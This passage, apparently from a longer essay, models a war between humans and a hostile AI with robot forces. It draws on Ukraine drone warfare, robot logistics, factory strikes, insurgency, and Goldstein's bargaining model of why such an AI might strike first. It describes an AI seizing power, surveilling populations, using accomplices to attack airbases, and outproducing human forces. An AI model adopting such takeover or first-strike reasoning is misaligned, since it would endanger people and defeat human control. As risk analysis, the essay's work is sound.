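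In a long war, ease of repair may matter as much as armor. Ukrainian units want vehicles that are mobile, durable and easy to fix, according to the Jerusalem Post. Western tanks protect their crews well but are hard to repair when damaged, so some units find locally made vehicles more effective.

### Guns, soldiers and batteries

Euromaidan Press reports that artillery caused about 80 percent of casualties at the start of the war in Ukraine, before small drones overtook it. Counted Russian artillery losses rose from 2,016 pieces in 2022 to 13,009 in 2024. Still, RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* concludes that precision weapons can't meet all of Russia's needs, and that Russia will combine them with traditional artillery. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes drones as adding to artillery, tanks and infantry rather than replacing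 them.

Shells would lose part of their effect against robots. Soldiers under bombardment take cover even when most of the shells miss, which gives the other side a chance to move. A robot doesn't panic, so it would keep working until a fragment hit something important, though its cameras, cables and joints are easy to damage. Artillery would probably be most effective against places where many robots gather, such as a charging station or a workshop.

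Infantry can also get through a line defended mainly by drones. Watling describes Russian soldiers who creep forward in groups of two to five under sheets that hide their body heat, carrying several days of supplies, while a command post tracks them by drone and directs them. Ukraine's drones kill many of them, but Ukraine has too few soldiers to cover the line, so others get through. A robot force made up mostly of flying machines might have the same weakness until it had enough ground robots to search every cellar. To shut a robot factory for good, an army would probably have to put soldiers in it.

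Robots might need fewer supplies than people expect. This matters because Watling finds that defenders can often hit supply vehicles more easily than the troops at the front. If 10,000 humanoids each had a two-kilowatt-hour battery, about the size in several current models, and recharged it four times a day, they would use 80,000 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator gets a little under four kilowatt-hours from a litre, so they would need about 21,000 litres a day, roughly one large tanker truck's load. By comparison, filling a hundred American tanks once takes 190,000 litres.

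Robots also need no food or medical evacuation. Their weak points would be the charging equipment that has to travel with them and the parts that no field workshop could make. If a data center did most of their computing, they would also need a reliable link to it, and losing the data center could disable thousands of them at once. As the distilled models showed, though, a small onboard model might handle simple tasks without a link.

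### Aircraft, missiles and robot factories

A long-range missile makes little sense against a single robot. One JASSM missile costs $2.6 million, as much as about 1,600 of the cheapest four-legged robots at around $1,600 each. The same missile is easier to justify against a factory that makes 10,000 robots a month. Because stocks are limited, commanders would want to save long-range missiles for factories, bridges and substations.

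Aircraft could destroy more buildings for less money once the AI's air defenses were gone, but their own bases would be in danger. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones in trucks to the edges of airfields deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged bombers on the ground. An armed AI with a few human accomplices could try the same. Training a replacement pilot also takes years, and a modern fighter needs many hours of maintenance for each hour it flies.

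Long-range drones are cheaper, but only about 10 percent of Ukraine's reach their targets, according to a RUSI study summarized in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. They still do a lot of damage because Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, and because Ukraine often picks sites with flammable or delicate material, where a few hits can set off much greater destruction. A robot factory full of lithium batteries might be such a site. But an AI could use the same weapons against human refineries and air bases, and people have far more of those to defend.

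Even a successful campaign against robot factories would take time. Researchers quoted by Forces News say Russia began its missile attacks on Ukraine hoping to paralyse the country quickly, but ended up trying to wear down its economy because important targets needed repeated strikes. Robot factories might be easier to destroy than power stations if there were only three, but harder if the AI had converted car plants in twenty countries.

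### Cheap drones on both sides

People would probably do much of their fighting with small attack drones, as the AI would. Ukraine's use of these drones rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimated that a brigade used several hundred a month but needed about 2,500. At 200,000 a month, a stock of 600,000 drones would last three months. The side that could make more drones would soon have a large advantage, regardless of how many each side had at the start.

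Human forces could also let trusted AI fly their drones, which would remove the shortage of pilots. But they would need to be sure that this AI was not working for the enemy, and they would lose more if they were wrong after handing over more drones. A mixed force, in which humans piloted some of the drones through fibre-optic cables, would be slower but harder for the enemy to turn against them.

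Scharre says drones have helped to freeze the front in Ukraine, because neither army can gather forces for an attack without being seen. A stalemate against an AI might help people if they used the time to cut off its power and parts, but it would favor the AI if the AI was expanding faster than they were.

### Would an insurgency outlast it?

Lightly armed fighters outlasted the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but Shulman expects an AI to show less restraint and to have much better surveillance. He also mentioned to Patel a device from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that people would have to wear, which could kill them by remote control at the first sign of rebellion. Shulman concludes that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier.

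In that argument, Shulman assumes that the AI already controls the sky, that the government has surrendered to it, and that it has enough computing power to interpret what billions of microphones pick up. On the earlier estimates, an AI with 300 million copies would have one for every 27 people on Earth, but an AI reduced to 900,000 hidden copies would have one for every 9,000. Simple software could do much of the listening, so even the smaller number might be enough in a city where everyone carried a phone. Listening would be less effective where people had thrown their phones away or the network had no power, and the AI would still need machines or human collaborators to arrest people.

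Fighting with little restraint has not always brought victory, either. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan in the 1980s with far less concern for civilians than the United States later showed. Perhaps a million Afghans died, and the Soviet army still left in 1989.

But the historical cases are weaker support for guerrillas than they seem. The fighters in Vietnam and Afghanistan had safe areas across a border and outside help. Saigon fell to a regular army with tanks and artillery, two years after American troops had left. Most importantly, the Americans and the Soviets could go home, and they did when their governments decided the war was no longer worth fighting. An AI fighting for its survival would have nowhere to withdraw to, and because its troops would be robots, it would face no pressure from soldiers' families to end the war.

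Guerrillas could do more harm to an AI that still depended on ordinary infrastructure. Power lines run for thousands of kilometres through empty country, and no force could guard every pylon. Human workers could also sabotage the machines they maintained. Both tactics would be most useful before the AI had enough robots to replace those workers and patrol the lines, which is roughly the same time limit that applies to missiles.

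Goldstein considers the opposite case, in which the AIs are the guerrillas. AI systems that lived and worked in a human state but had few rights might start a civil war even without good coordination. Countries with weak political institutions would be the most vulnerable, and a victory in one could give the AIs a state of their own. In such a war, human soldiers would have the tanks but, like the Americans, would struggle to find targets for them.

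### Why a peace bargain might not hold

If an AI's strength grows faster than human strength, force against it works best early, when people have the least proof that they need it. Goldstein's paper explains why the two sides might fail to make peace even if both understood this and agreed on who was stronger.

The explanation extends his model of bargaining over resources to two rounds. Suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything from then on. People have a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but only a 30 percent chance next year. (These numbers are invented.)

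- If they fight this year, people can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10, or 130. The AI can expect 0.3 × 200 − 10, or 50.
- If they wait and fight next year, people can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10, or 20, from that year. The AI therefore never has to offer them more than 20 next year to keep the peace.
- Even if the AI gave people all 100 units this year, they could count on only 120 in total. They do better by attacking now.

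Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 100 this year and 35 next year, because people would end up with 135 and the AI with 65. Even if the AI sincerely promised this, by next year it would be strong enough to cut the 35 to 20, and people know that today. An AI that expects them to reason this way has a motive to strike first.

The risk of war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. If the human chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, people could expect at least 50 next year, and peace would be worth 150 to them. Goldstein cites research suggesting that rational rivals can often adjust to gradual change, but that sudden jumps are more likely to lead to war. He thinks AI could produce such jumps, because models sometimes gain abilities unexpectedly as they grow and AI may speed up its own improvement.

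Some compromises would shift power. Accepting an off switch would make the AI weaker, and permission to improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein compares these to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whichever country holds it. He recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, which would reduce the reason to attack early. A verified cap on robot factories might do the same, and inspectors can count factories more easily than they can measure intelligence.

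Goldstein's argument explains why a preventive war might happen, but it is a poor reason to start one on thin evidence, since the numbers above apply only if the AI would use its strength. If it would have stayed obedient, people would be destroying their own factories for nothing. A preventive strike can also backfire. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons program.

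### When the balance would turn

A simple production race shows how much an early strike could be worth. Suppose human forces start with 600,000 combat drones and robots and add 50,000 a month. The AI starts with none, but has three factories that each make 50,000 a month, or 150,000 in all. If S is the human side's starting lead, h its monthly output and a the AI's, the AI catches up after

t = S / (a − h)

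months. That is 600,000 divided by 100,000, or six months. Destroying a factory lowers a, and the date moves as follows.

| What people destroy | When the AI catches up |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 |
| One factory at the start | Month 12 |
| One factory at the start, which the AI rebuilds in eight months | Month 10 |
| One factory after three months | Month 9 |
| One factory after five months | Month 7 |
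| Two factories at the start | Never |

The same successful strike gains six months at the start but only one month if people wait until the fifth month. Destroying two factories at once helps more than twice as much as destroying one, because the AI's output then only equals the human side's and the AI never catches up.

In these numbers, all machines are equal and none are lost in battle. Shulman told Patel that American-led forces in the Iraq wars inflicted roughly 100 casualties for each one they suffered in the initial fighting, largely because their weapons were better at finding and hitting targets. An AI might have a similar advantage. If each of its machines were worth just two of the human side's, it would catch up in about two and a half months instead of six. People could do better than the example suggests if they had more factories, which they certainly do now.

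If the AI uses its robots to build more factories, the longer people wait to strike, the more factories they would have to destroy to cause the same delay. Suppose the AI's output doubles every six months, as production of humanoid robots recently has. Losing a third of that output would set it back about three and a half months, whenever the strike came. An AI with three factories today would have twelve in a year, so people would then have to destroy four instead of one.
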